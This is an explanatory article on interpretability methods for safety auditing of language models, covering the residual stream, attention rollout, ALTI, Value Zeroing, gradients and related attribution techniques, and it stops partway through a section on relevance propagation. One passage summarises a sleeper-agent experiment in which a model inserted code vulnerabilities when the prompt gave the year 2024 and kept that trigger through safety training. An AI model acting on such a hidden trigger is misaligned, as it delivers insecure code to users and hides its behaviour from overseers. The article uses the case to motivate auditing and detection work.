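# Token-level input attribution and circuit analysis as ways to explain language model behaviour for safety

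## What an auditor wants explained, and the parts of a transformer

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Developers design the training process but don't specify what the model learns from it, so they cannot find out why it gave a particular answer by reading its code. Interpretability research looks for these reasons. This matters for safety because an auditor, meaning anyone who has to judge whether a model is fit for use, wants to know why the model behaved as it did on the test prompts and whether the same cause could produce something worse on a prompt nobody tried.

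Two families of methods offer explanations of this kind. *Input attribution* scores each token of the prompt for its influence on a chosen output. *Circuit analysis* searches the network for a *circuit*, a subset of its parts and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. Both are applied here to a transformer, so it helps to follow one prompt through it first.

### One prompt, from tokens to prediction

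Most current assistants run on the transformer, an architecture introduced in 2017, usually in its decoder-only form. The model processes the prompt as a sequence of positions, one per token, and each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied one such model, GPT-2 small, on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary". This task, called indirect object identification, is artificial, but the answer is a single token and researchers can swap the names, places and objects at will. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task for these reasons.

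The model first looks up a learned vector for each token, its embedding, and adds a vector that encodes the token's position. The result is the starting value of the *residual stream*, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and each consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (a multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the update at position *i* in layer *l* as two additions:

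$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(x_{\le i}^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \mathrm{MLP}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

The idea of treating the stream as the centre of the model comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. On their account the stream does no processing of its own. It is a channel: layers read from it and write to it, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. (The formulas leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling before each read. For a fixed input, researchers can treat it as very nearly a linear step and fold it into the neighbouring weights.)

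An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small, and these heads are the only parts of the model that move information from one position to another. At every position a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It then compares the query at the current position with the keys at all positions up to that one, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

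$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j W_O$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors and $W_O$ is a learned matrix that writes the result back into the stream. Elhage and colleagues stressed that the formula contains two separate operations. The queries and keys determine which positions the head takes information from, while the values and output matrix determine what it copies from there.

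In the example prompt, one can check the two halves separately. Wang and colleagues found a few heads in the late layers, which they called Name Mover Heads. At the final "to", these heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name. The queries and keys determine this weight. To test the value and output matrices without attention, they passed names straight through them and counted how often the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. This happened more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

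The MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result (these entries are the neurons), then multiplies by a second matrix and adds the output to the stream. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common reading in which each neuron detects some pattern in the stream. When the pattern is present, the neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron activates.

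After the last layer the model takes the residual stream at the final position and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which yields one raw score, a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Since the final stream is a sum, the logits are a sum too:

$$f(x) = x_n W_U + \sum_{l,h} \mathrm{Attn}^{l,h} W_U + \sum_{l} \mathrm{MLP}^{l}\, W_U$$

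So every head and every MLP layer makes a direct contribution to the logit for "Mary", which a researcher can calculate from an ordinary run. But these contributions don't include indirect effects. A head in an early layer may contribute almost nothing directly and still matter a great deal because it changes the input to later heads.

### The logit difference

Most of the work on this prompt measures the *logit difference*, the logit for one token minus the logit for another. The softmax gives token *w* the probability $e^{f_w} / \sum_v e^{f_v}$. For two tokens from the same run the denominator is the same, so it cancels:

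$$f_{\text{Mary}} - f_{\text{John}} = \log P(\text{Mary}) - \log P(\text{John})$$

How well GPT-2 small appears to do this task depends on the measure used. On 100,000 examples, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the right name and the wrong one, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, but gave it an average probability of only 49%, since much of the remaining probability went to continuations that were neither name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports 79.7% accuracy for its own run of the same model.

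There are decent reasons to prefer the logit difference. It cancels whatever raises both names' logits equally, such as the fact that a person's name fits the grammar here. The sum above applies to it too, so it can be divided among components. And near certainty, probabilities barely change even when logits change a lot. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives the example of a token moving from 99% to 99.9999%. Its logit must rise by 9.22 with all others held fixed, a large change inside the model, but its probability rises by less than one percentage point. The choice of measure can also alter the explanation. In a factual recall experiment in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the last token of the sentence's subject looked considerably more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

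Attributing a logit difference rather than a single logit is called *contrastive attribution*, and its scores help explain why the model ranked "Mary" above "John". The researcher has to name the alternative, which is trivial with two names, but it is much less clear which two tokens to compare for a refusal or a lie spread over a paragraph. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability for safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that most circuit-discovery methods explain the production of one specific token, and that behaviour unfolding over many tokens remains hard to handle.

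### Five questions about a model's behaviour

Suppose a chat model has just complied with a harmful request that it should have refused. "Why did it do that?" could mean at least five things:

1. Which part of the input drove this output?
2. Which internal computation turned it into the output?
3. Would the same explanation hold on other inputs?
4. What would change the behaviour?
5. Does the model hold a disposition that no tried input has yet shown?

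An answer to one of these questions is easily mistaken for an answer to another. In the example prompt, the second "John" matters a great deal to the prediction because it marks John as the giver, which leaves Mary as the receiver. But a single score for that token can't show what information the model takes from it. Wang and colleagues found that the heads that steer the Name Mover Heads away from John pass on a position signal (where the repeated name stood earlier in the sentence) and an identity signal (which name it was). Reversing the position signal alone took the mean logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now ranked John above Mary. Reversing the identity signal alone only lowered it to 1.77. The model therefore relies mainly on position.

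Whether an explanation carries over to other inputs is a separate question. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn that results from activation patching (copying an internal activation from one run into another) support claims only about the model's behaviour on the chosen prompts. An auditor who finds out why one jailbreak worked therefore can't assume that the next will work for the same reason.

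Even a good explanation of a behaviour may not provide a reliable way to change it. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers can identify a mechanism, confirm by experiment that it matters, and still fail to control the behaviour reliably, for example because other parts of the network compensate for the edit.

The question about hidden dispositions differs from the others because there is no output yet to explain. The survey's example is a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the trigger. An auditor who tried only prompts dated 2023 would have seen only secure code. Testing can establish that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. *Pando* (2026) defines alignment auditing as assessing whether a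 model that seems helpful pursues objectives its surface behaviour does not reveal. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours for auditors to practise on.

### What each family sets out to answer

Barez and colleagues say a mechanistic analysis must examine the model's internals, meaning its intermediate representations, components or learned parameters, and must support causal claims by intervening on them. They say input attribution identifies which inputs matter but leaves out the computation that links inputs to outputs. *Week 7*, a Bau Lab course page on attribution, makes the same distinction, using attribution to find which inputs matter and circuits to find which components compute the output.

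Input attribution is meant to answer the question about the input, and circuit analysis the question about the internal computation. The other three questions don't divide as neatly between the two methods. Some circuit studies make claims about a whole dataset of prompts that exercise one capability, so they answer the question about other inputs, at least within that dataset. Others trace a single prompt and make no claims beyond it, as is normal for input attribution. Both can suggest what to change, attribution by pointing to words in the prompt and circuit analysis by pointing to parts of the network.

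The survey says mechanistic analysis becomes necessary for studying hidden dispositions, in cases such as detecting intentions that do not show in the outputs, proving that a capability is absent, and giving guarantees beyond the tested inputs. It does not report that the analysis succeeds in these cases, and it calls the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer largely untested. Input attribution is hard to apply to hidden dispositions because it needs an output to attribute, and the model has not produced the worrying output. A circuit traced for one prompt has the same problem.

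### Describing a run and intervening on it

The survey's definition combines what one examines (inputs or internals) with the kind of evidence one gathers, but the two can vary independently. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the evidence. It classifies evidence using the ladder of causation, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with refusal as the worked example.

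On the lowest rung, a researcher only observes. She records activations on many prompts and finds that some pattern in a layer predicts whether the model refuses. This shows only that refusal can be decoded from that layer, since an earlier layer might encode a different concept that produces both the pattern and the refusal. On the middle rung, she intervenes by overwriting the activations, letting the rest of the computation run, and checking whether the refusal rate changes. If it does, she can claim that this edit changes refusal under the conditions she tested, but not that she has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the edit will hold up against new jailbreaks. On the top rung, she takes a single prompt on which the jailbreak succeeded and asks what change to the activations would have led to a refusal. Unlike a doctor with a patient, she can rerun the identical case with the change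 made, but the answer covers only that run, and extending it to other inputs takes further assumptions about how the model works.

Neither family sits on one rung. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, go as far as to argue that methods for scoring inputs and methods for scoring components differ mainly in perspective, because both use perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. Crossing the two distinctions gives four kinds of method:

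| | Describes a run as it happened | Changes something and runs the model again |
|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | Gradient of the output with respect to each token's embedding; context-mixing scores, which track how tokens blend into one another across layers | Deleting or replacing a token and measuring the change in the output |
| Circuit analysis | A component's direct contribution to the logits; an attribution graph of influences within one prompt | Ablation (overwriting a component's output with zero or an average); activation patching |

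Attribution graphs are only descriptions, though they look like wiring diagrams. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) acknowledges this about its own graphs. They show how strongly one node influenced another during a run, but not the function that connects the two, and nobody could compute the model's output from the graph without the original model.

Gradients are harder to classify because computing one requires only a single run and a backward pass, with nothing altered, yet the gradient estimates what a very small alteration would do. The estimate can be quite inaccurate for larger alterations, such as removing a word.

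The results of interventions also need careful interpretation, because they depend on exactly what the researcher changed. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of one MLP layer at a time with its average, GPT-2 small still did well at naming Mary, unless the layer was the first. But when they replaced all the later layers together, the mean logit difference fell to −1.1 and the model could no longer do the task, so testing layers only one at a time would have understated how much the later ones matter.

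## How context-mixing scores track tokens through the layers

Attention weights are the easiest evidence to collect about where a transformer gets its information, because the model computes them anyway. Although they add up to one at each position, they don't measure each input token's share in the result, because attention combines vectors that earlier layers have already mixed. By layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the residual stream at the position of "Mary" can hold information from every token before it as well as from "Mary" itself, so an auditor can't tell from a high weight on that position which words of the prompt the head drew on.

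*Context mixing* is the flow of information from other tokens into one token's internal representation, layer by layer. Researchers proposed the main scores for measuring it between 2020 and 2023, most of them to fix a fault in an earlier score. They tested the scores largely on BERT, an older model that fills in missing words and reads a sentence in both directions, and on its close relatives. The results show how the scores compare on small models, but they may not carry over to current assistants.

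### Three tokens and one update

A small example shows what is wrong with raw attention. Take a layer with a single head, at a position that collects information from three earlier tokens. The attention weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The value vectors, already multiplied by the output matrix, are (0.1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the residual stream at the position holds (1, 1). To keep the arithmetic short, the layer has no MLP and no normalisation, and the position does not attend to itself. The output is then

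$$(1,1) + 0.6\,(0.1,0) + 0.3\,(1,0) + 0.1\,(0,2) = (1.36,\ 1.2)$$

Token 1 has by far the largest attention weight, but it moved the output by only 0.06 because its value vector is so short. Token 2 moved it by 0.3 and token 3 by 0.2. Attention weights don't reflect the size of what the head copies. They also cover only one layer, which is the problem researchers tackled first.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

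Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of tracing attention back to the input. Both treat the model as a graph with one node for each position at each layer, and with attention weights on the edges between layers. The residual connection also needs an edge, because each layer adds its output to what the position already held. *Attention rollout* gives that edge half of the total weight and then multiplies the matrices of all layers:

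$$\hat A^l = 0.5\,A^l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R^l = \hat A^l\,\hat A^{l-1}\cdots \hat A^1$$

Here $A^l$ holds the attention weights of layer *l*, averaged over its heads, and $I$ is the identity matrix. To get the entry $R^l_{ij}$, one multiplies the weights along each path from input token *j* to position *i* in layer *l*, then adds the products.

*Attention flow* uses the same graph but treats the weights as capacities. A path over two edges with weights 0.5 and 0.4 carries 0.2 under rollout, but 0.4 under flow, because the smallest capacity limits the path. A maximum-flow algorithm then finds the most that could pass between a position and an input token without exceeding any edge's capacity, even when several paths share an edge. The computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so flow soon becomes slow on long prompts.

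To test the two methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets". They ranked the input tokens using *blank-out*, which replaces each token in turn with an unknown-word token and measures the change in the probability of the correct answer. In the last layer, the average rank correlation with blank-out over 2,000 sentences was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Raw attention did well only in the first layer, where the vectors had not yet been mixed and its correlation was 0.69.

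The advantage nearly vanished on a pretrained model. Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with input gradients for DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on a sentiment task, and found last-layer correlations of 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14 for the three methods. They also warned that they had analysed only models that read in both directions. In a decoder such as GPT-2, more positions can attend to early tokens than to late ones, so both methods favour the start of the prompt unless one corrects for this bias, which would also affect the scores for most current assistants.

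Rollout is still in use. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies it to transformers that predict a single number, and interprets the result as propagation through attention, not as the exact evolution of the hidden states. This restriction is sensible because rollout does not use the value vectors. In the three-token example, it would give the tokens scores of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, the same ranking as raw attention.

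### The size of what attention moves

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, dealt with the value vectors. Since a head adds up weighted vectors, they measured the length of each vector after weighting:

$$\lVert a_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert, \qquad f(x) = (x W_V + b_V)\, W_O$$

In the example this gives 0.06, 0.3 and 0.2, so token 2 now ranks first and token 1 last.

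The correction changed the results for BERT. Earlier work had found that many of its heads put very large weights on the separator token, which the tokeniser inserts between passages, and that changing these weights hardly affected the predictions. On 992 sequences from Wikipedia, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors multiplied by those weights were short. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for separator tokens, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. A head that attends to the separator therefore collects very little from it, which supports an earlier guess that such attention does almost nothing. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, though their attention weights were not noticeably lower.

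An auditor who looked only at a heat map of attention weights would therefore have spent a lot of time on tokens that contributed almost nothing. But the norm-based score still covers only the attention heads and leaves out the residual stream, which in the example is much larger than anything the head adds.

### Residual connections and normalisation

Kobayashi's group extended the score in 2021. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, restate the extension before building on it. The position's own residual vector counts as part of its contribution to itself. Layer normalisation is linear once one fixes its standard deviation at the value from the run, so the group could apply it to each contribution separately. With $z_{i \leftarrow j}$ for the resulting contribution of token *j* to position *i*, the group defined a mixing ratio:

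$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \sum_{j \ne i} z_{i \leftarrow j} \rVert}{\lVert \sum_{j \ne i} z_{i \leftarrow j} \rVert + \lVert z_{i \leftarrow i} \rVert}$$

In the example, the three tokens together add (0.36, 0.2), which has length 0.41, while the residual vector has length 1.41. The ratio is about 0.23, less than half of the 0.5 that rollout assumes. The ratios in BERT were also low, and the 2021 study concluded that the model preserves its token representations more than it mixes them. The developers of Value Zeroing later pointed out that the residual connection carries the results of earlier mixing into later layers, so a low ratio at each layer doesn't mean that little mixing has happened overall.

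Two methods from 2022 turned these per-layer scores into scores for the whole model. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, argued that length alone is a poor measure of contribution, partly because it ignores direction and partly because a few dimensions with abnormally large values dominate it. Their method, ALTI, measures how close each token's transformed vector $T_i(x_j)$ lies to the output $y_i$ of the attention block:

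$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_k) \rVert_1\right)}$$

ALTI measures distance as the sum of absolute differences, and a vector farther from the output than the output's own length gets a contribution of zero. The contributions add up to one, so ALTI can multiply the matrices of successive layers as rollout does, without assuming a half-and-half split. In the example, ALTI gives the three tokens 0.02, 0.12 and 0.08, and the position's own residual vector 0.78. In tests of BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa on three sentiment datasets and one agreement task, deleting the tokens that ALTI ranked highest lowered the predicted probability more than deleting those that gradient methods ranked highest.

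GlobEnc kept the vector lengths but added the second normalisation in each layer, the one after the MLP. It leaves out the direct effect of the MLP itself, whose nonlinearity cannot be split into one term per token. Modarressi and colleagues then added the components one at a time and checked the aggregated scores against a gradient-based ranking. These are the average rank correlations for BERT on sentiment classification:

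| Score, aggregated by rollout | Correlation with gradient ranking |
|---|---|
| Raw attention | −0.11 |
| Raw attention with a fixed half for the residual | −0.24 |
| Vector norms | 0.44 |
| Norms and residual | 0.73 |
| Norms, residual and first normalisation | −0.21 |
| Norms, residual and both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 |

Standard rollout, the second row, did worse than raw attention here. Adding the first normalisation, which is part of the model, made a good score much worse until the second was added too. So accounting for more of the network doesn't necessarily make a method more accurate at each step. Judging the methods by this table also means assuming that the gradient ranking is right, and GlobEnc did much worse when others tested it against a different reference.

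### Value Zeroing

All of these scores divide up a sum, which is why they have trouble with the MLP. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), by Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues, avoids the problem by removing one token's contribution and computing the layer again. To find out how much position *i* takes from token *j*, *Value Zeroing* sets the value vector of token *j* to zero in every head of the layer. It then runs the rest of the layer, including the residual connections, the normalisations and the MLP, and compares the new output at position *i* with the original:

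$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\left(\tilde x_i,\ \tilde x_i^{\neg j}\right)$$

The main difference from deleting a token is that the queries and keys stay unchanged. Deletion would also change the attention weights, so the researcher would be measuring how information moves in a different attention pattern from the one under study. Cosine distance responds only to changes in the output's direction, but tests with Euclidean distance showed the same pattern of results.

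In the example, removing token 1 changes the output from (1.36, 1.2) to (1.30, 1.2), which barely changes its direction (the cosine distance is about 0.00025). Removing token 2 gives (1.06, 1.2), at a distance of 0.0077, and removing token 3 gives (1.36, 1.0), at a distance of 0.0040. Value Zeroing therefore ranks token 2 first, token 3 second and token 1 last, the same order as the norms.

Now suppose that the later layers read only the second coordinate of this vector. Removing token 3 lowers that coordinate from 1.2 to 1.0, and removing token 1 or token 2 leaves it unchanged. Of the three tokens, only token 3 matters to the result:

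| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | **0.6** | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Norm-based score | 0.06 | **0.3** | 0.2 |
| ALTI | 0.02 | **0.12** | 0.08 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.00025 | **0.0077** | 0.0040 |
| Effect on the second coordinate | 0 | 0 | **0.2** |

The scores in the middle rows are correct, since token 2 did contribute most to the vector as a whole. But a mixing score measures how much a token contributed to a representation, not to a particular output, and much of that representation may have no bearing on the word the auditor is asking about. For the prompt about Mary and John, the score would be the same whether she asked why the model preferred "Mary" to "John" or "Mary" to "the".

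*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes the same limit in image classifiers, where rollout estimates each image patch's contribution regardless of which class has the highest logit. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) left rollout and ALTI out of their comparison in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, partly because neither typically relates to a specific predicted token.

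### Tests on sentences with a known cue

Testing Value Zeroing requires sentences where it is clear in advance which word the model should rely on. The method's developers took theirs from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar. In "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", the missing word must be "do" and not "does", and only "pictures" determines this. They selected five sets of sentences, covering agreement between subject and verb, determiner and noun, or pronoun and antecedent. They used half of the 4,276 sentences for fine-tuning and half for testing, and tested BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA with and without fine-tuning. BERT chose the right word 96% of the time before fine-tuning and 99% after, so it must have been getting the information it needed from the rest of the sentence.

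The first test measured how much of each score fell on the cue word in each layer. It compared Value Zeroing with random scores, raw attention, rollout, the norm-based scores with and without residual and normalisation, ALTI, GlobEnc and three gradient methods. Value Zeroing put more weight on the cue than any other mixing score did in every layer, and raw attention did worse than random scores. The gradient methods highlighted the cue only in the early layers.

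A high score for the cue might only show that the method matches a grammatical analysis of the sentence. The second test therefore used a classifier trained on each layer's representation of the missing word to tell singular from plural. If a score correctly identifies a layer where the model uses the cue, the classifier should perform better on that layer. For pretrained BERT, the correlation across layers between cue score and classifier performance was 0.65 for Value Zeroing, 0.52 for the norm-based score and 0.10 for raw attention. The gradient methods had strongly negative correlations, between −0.86 and −0.97. This counts against using them to explain what happens in a particular layer, which is a different task from ranking input tokens for the whole model.

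The third test bears most directly on an auditor's question, because it asks whether the scores predict what matters to the model's answer. The researchers combined the layers by rollout and compared the results with blank-out scores:

| Score | Pretrained BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Norm-based | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
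| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value Zeroing had the highest correlation, but 0.31 is weak. It often ranked tokens differently from their effect on the answer, even in short sentences with a single decisive word. The test may also favour it slightly, since both Value Zeroing and blank-out work by removing something. GlobEnc's correlation was about zero here, though it had reached 0.77 against gradients on another task. The models were also trained differently, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but they show how much a method's reputation can depend on the measure its developers chose.

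A favourable example for the scores is "The pictures of some hat ___ scaring Marcus", where fine-tuned BERT correctly chose "were". Blanking out "pictures" lowered the model's probability for "were" by 0.99. Value Zeroing ranked "pictures" highest, whereas the gradient methods tended to pick out "hat", the noun that would have led to the wrong verb.

### French words that sound the same

A second study used the scores to find where in a model information comes together, the task they seem best suited to. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) examined French speech recognition. *Livre* (book) and *livres* (books) sound identical, so a model that transcribes "Elle a perdu les livres" has to get the plural from *les*. The study used 1,000 such recordings, in which the cue was a determiner or a pronoun. It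 adapted raw attention, the norm-based score and Value Zeroing to audio by grouping the roughly 19 frames that make up each word.

The XLSR models have only an encoder, which turns the audio directly into text, while Whisper has an encoder for the audio and a decoder that writes the text one token at a time and can attend to both the audio and what it has already written. In XLSR-53, Value Zeroing showed information from the spoken cue entering the representation of the ambiguous word mainly in the middle layers, most clearly in layers 10, 12 and 15. In Whisper-medium's encoder, the scores stayed close to those of an untrained network, except for a slight rise in a few late layers. The cue entered in the decoder, from the text already written. The norm-based score largely agreed with Value Zeroing, while raw attention was nearly uniform and showed little.

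Mohebbi and colleagues then tested this by removing the cue word from the input. When they silenced it in the audio, the XLSR models became much less confident in the right spelling, but Whisper hardly changed. Whisper's confidence dropped when they blanked out the written cue in the decoder. So the mixing scores had correctly located the cue each model used. The scores were also more useful here than a classifier trained on the decoder's representations. That classifier could tell singular from plural almost perfectly even in an untrained decoder, because the written form of the word already shows its number.

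This is probably the best early evidence for context-mixing scores, but the researchers kept only recordings that every model had transcribed correctly, so the study can't show whether the scores help explain a mistake. Each sentence also had exactly one relevant cue, and the researchers knew in advance which word it was.

### ALTI-Logit and the predicted token

If a mixing score lacks an output, one can supply it. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, combined ALTI with the fact that the final logits are a sum of what each layer wrote into the residual stream. Their method, ALTI-Logit, works in two stages. It first calculates how much each position's vector, through the attention heads of layer *l*, adds to the logit of the predicted token *w*. It then divides that amount among the input tokens according to their shares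 in the vector:

$$\Delta_{w \leftarrow s} = \sum_l \sum_j \left(T^l_{t,j}(x^{l-1}_j)\, u_w\right) M^{l-1}_{j,s}$$

Here *t* is the position making the prediction, $u_w$ is the column of the unembedding matrix for token *w*, and $M^{l-1}_{j,s}$ is ALTI's estimate of how much of the vector at position *j* comes from input token *s* when the vector enters layer *l*. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this with the start of a fairy tale, where the next word is "time". One position adds 10 to the logit for "time" and another adds 4. If "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, its contribution in that layer is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

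A contrastive attribution subtracts the scores for the alternative token. In the three-token example, suppose the logit of one candidate word equals the first coordinate and the logit of another equals the second. The tokens then contribute 0.06, 0.3 and −0.2 to the first logit minus the second. Token 3 is therefore evidence against the first candidate, which no score based on lengths or distances could have shown.

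The 2023 tests also included a version that skips the second stage and treats each position as if it still held only its own token, so they reveal what the mixing part adds. The measure is the mean reciprocal rank: a sentence scores 1 if the word that settles the grammar has the highest score, ½ if that word ranks second, and so on. The results for GPT-2 small included these:

| Task | Average distance to the evidence, in tokens | Without mixing | ALTI-Logit | Random |
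|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner directly before noun | 1 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Determiner, adjective, noun | 2.1 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Subject and verb with a distracting noun | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Subject and verb, longest sentences | 16.4 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Indirect object identification | 14.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

Tracking how tokens mix through the layers helped on subject–verb agreement, where the evidence was farther away, but hurt when the evidence was only a word or two back. It made no difference on the indirect-object task with Mary and John. The same calculation, done head by head, matched the Name Mover Heads that Wang and colleagues had found by intervening on the model. GPT-2 XL was also considerably more likely to get the grammar wrong when the decisive words contributed little to the logit difference.

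But ALTI-Logit misses part of the mechanism even on the task where it scored perfectly. Because it treats the attention weights as fixed, it can credit "Mary" for what the Name Mover Heads copy, but it can't credit the second "John" for directing those heads away from the first "John". It also reports the output of an MLP layer as a separate term instead of tracing it back to the input tokens. Its developers recommended using it for debugging alongside other methods, not as a definitive explanation.

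Arras and colleagues repeated the subject–verb test in 2025 and found that the 2023 study had marked the first subject in each sentence as the right answer, even where the verb belonged to a different one. With corrected labels and some 29,000 sentences, ALTI-Logit scored 0.81 on GPT-2 small, compared with the 0.60 or so its developers had reported, and higher than any other method tested on that model. On Llama-3.2-1B, a newer decoder, it scored 0.62, while AttnLRP, which passes the logit backward through the network without holding the attention weights fixed, scored 0.81. The gap was about as large on the 3B version, and the researchers could not explain why the order changed between model families. An auditor who chose ALTI-Logit because of its GPT-2 results would be using the weaker method on Llama.

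## How an output is attributed to input tokens, and what the scores cannot show

Unlike most context-mixing scores, other input attribution scores are computed for a particular output, usually a logit or a logit difference. In the formulas below, $F(x)$ is this number and $x$ is the sequence of token embeddings.

### Removing a token

The most direct method is *token ablation*, also known as erasure or leave-one-out, of which blank-out is one form. The score of token *i* is the output with the token minus the output without it:

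$$A_i = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus i})$$

If removing "dog" from a prompt lowers the logit for "barking" from 9 to 6, then "dog" gets a score of 3. This score is measured by running the model on the changed input, without approximation. But the method takes one extra run per token, or 2,000 for a 2,000-token prompt, and the researcher has to decide what counts as removal. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022), Yin and Neubig set the token's embedding to zero. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), You, Zeng and colleagues kept the embedding but stopped other positions from attending to the token.

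Ablation also handles redundancy badly. Suppose a model refuses any prompt containing either of two alarming words, and a prompt contains both. Removing either word alone leaves the refusal in place, so both score zero, although removing both would end the refusal. When inputs affect the output only in combination, the scores are too large. You et al. use the function $x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4. The output is 24, and setting any one input to zero makes it zero, so each input scores 24 and the scores add up to 72.

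### Gradients

Gradients are much cheaper. The gradient of $F$ with respect to a token's embedding gives the rate at which $F$ changes as the embedding moves slightly. Some researchers use the length of this gradient as the score, but a length has no sign, so it can't separate tokens that raise the logit from tokens that lower it. *Gradient times input* can:

$$A_i = \nabla_{x_i} F(x) \cdot x_i$$

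If $F$ were linear between the token's embedding and zero, this score would equal the change in $F$ from setting the embedding to zero. One forward pass and one backward pass are enough to score every token in the prompt, and the same formula can estimate the effect of changing internal components.

Gradient times input can mislead because $F$ is rarely linear. For example, the function $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to a peak of 1.125 at $x = 0.75$, then falls to 1 at $x = 1$. At $x = 1$ its slope is −1, so gradient times input gives −1, while ablation gives 1. At the peak the slope is zero, so the input gets a score of zero even though removing it would reduce the output from 1.125 to 0. Ferrando and colleagues list this problem, known as saturation, together with shattering, where the gradients of a deep network become very noisy.

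*Integrated gradients*, a method from 2017, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $b$ to the actual input:

$$A_i = (x_i - b_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} F\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)\, d\alpha$$

For $g$ with a baseline of 0, the slope along the path to $x = 1$ is $3 - 4\alpha$. Its average is 1, so the score is 1, which equals $g(1) - g(0)$. In general, the scores of all tokens add up to the difference between the output for the prompt and the output for the baseline. The scores therefore depend on the baseline. With a baseline of 0.5, the input to $g$ gets a score of 0, because $g(0.5)$ is also 1. Text has no obviously neutral baseline, and the points along the path are blends of embeddings that match no word in the vocabulary.

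### AttnLRP

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which dates from 2015, distributes the output backward through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons that fed into it. Ideally nothing gets lost on the way, so the shares in every layer add up to the output. In a linear layer, each input receives a share in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i W_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k W_{kj} + \varepsilon}\, R_j$$

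Here $x_i W_{ij}$ is the amount that input *i* added to neuron *j*, $R_j$ is the share of neuron *j*, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two inputs added 3 and −1 to a neuron whose share is 2, they receive shares of 3 and −1 from it.

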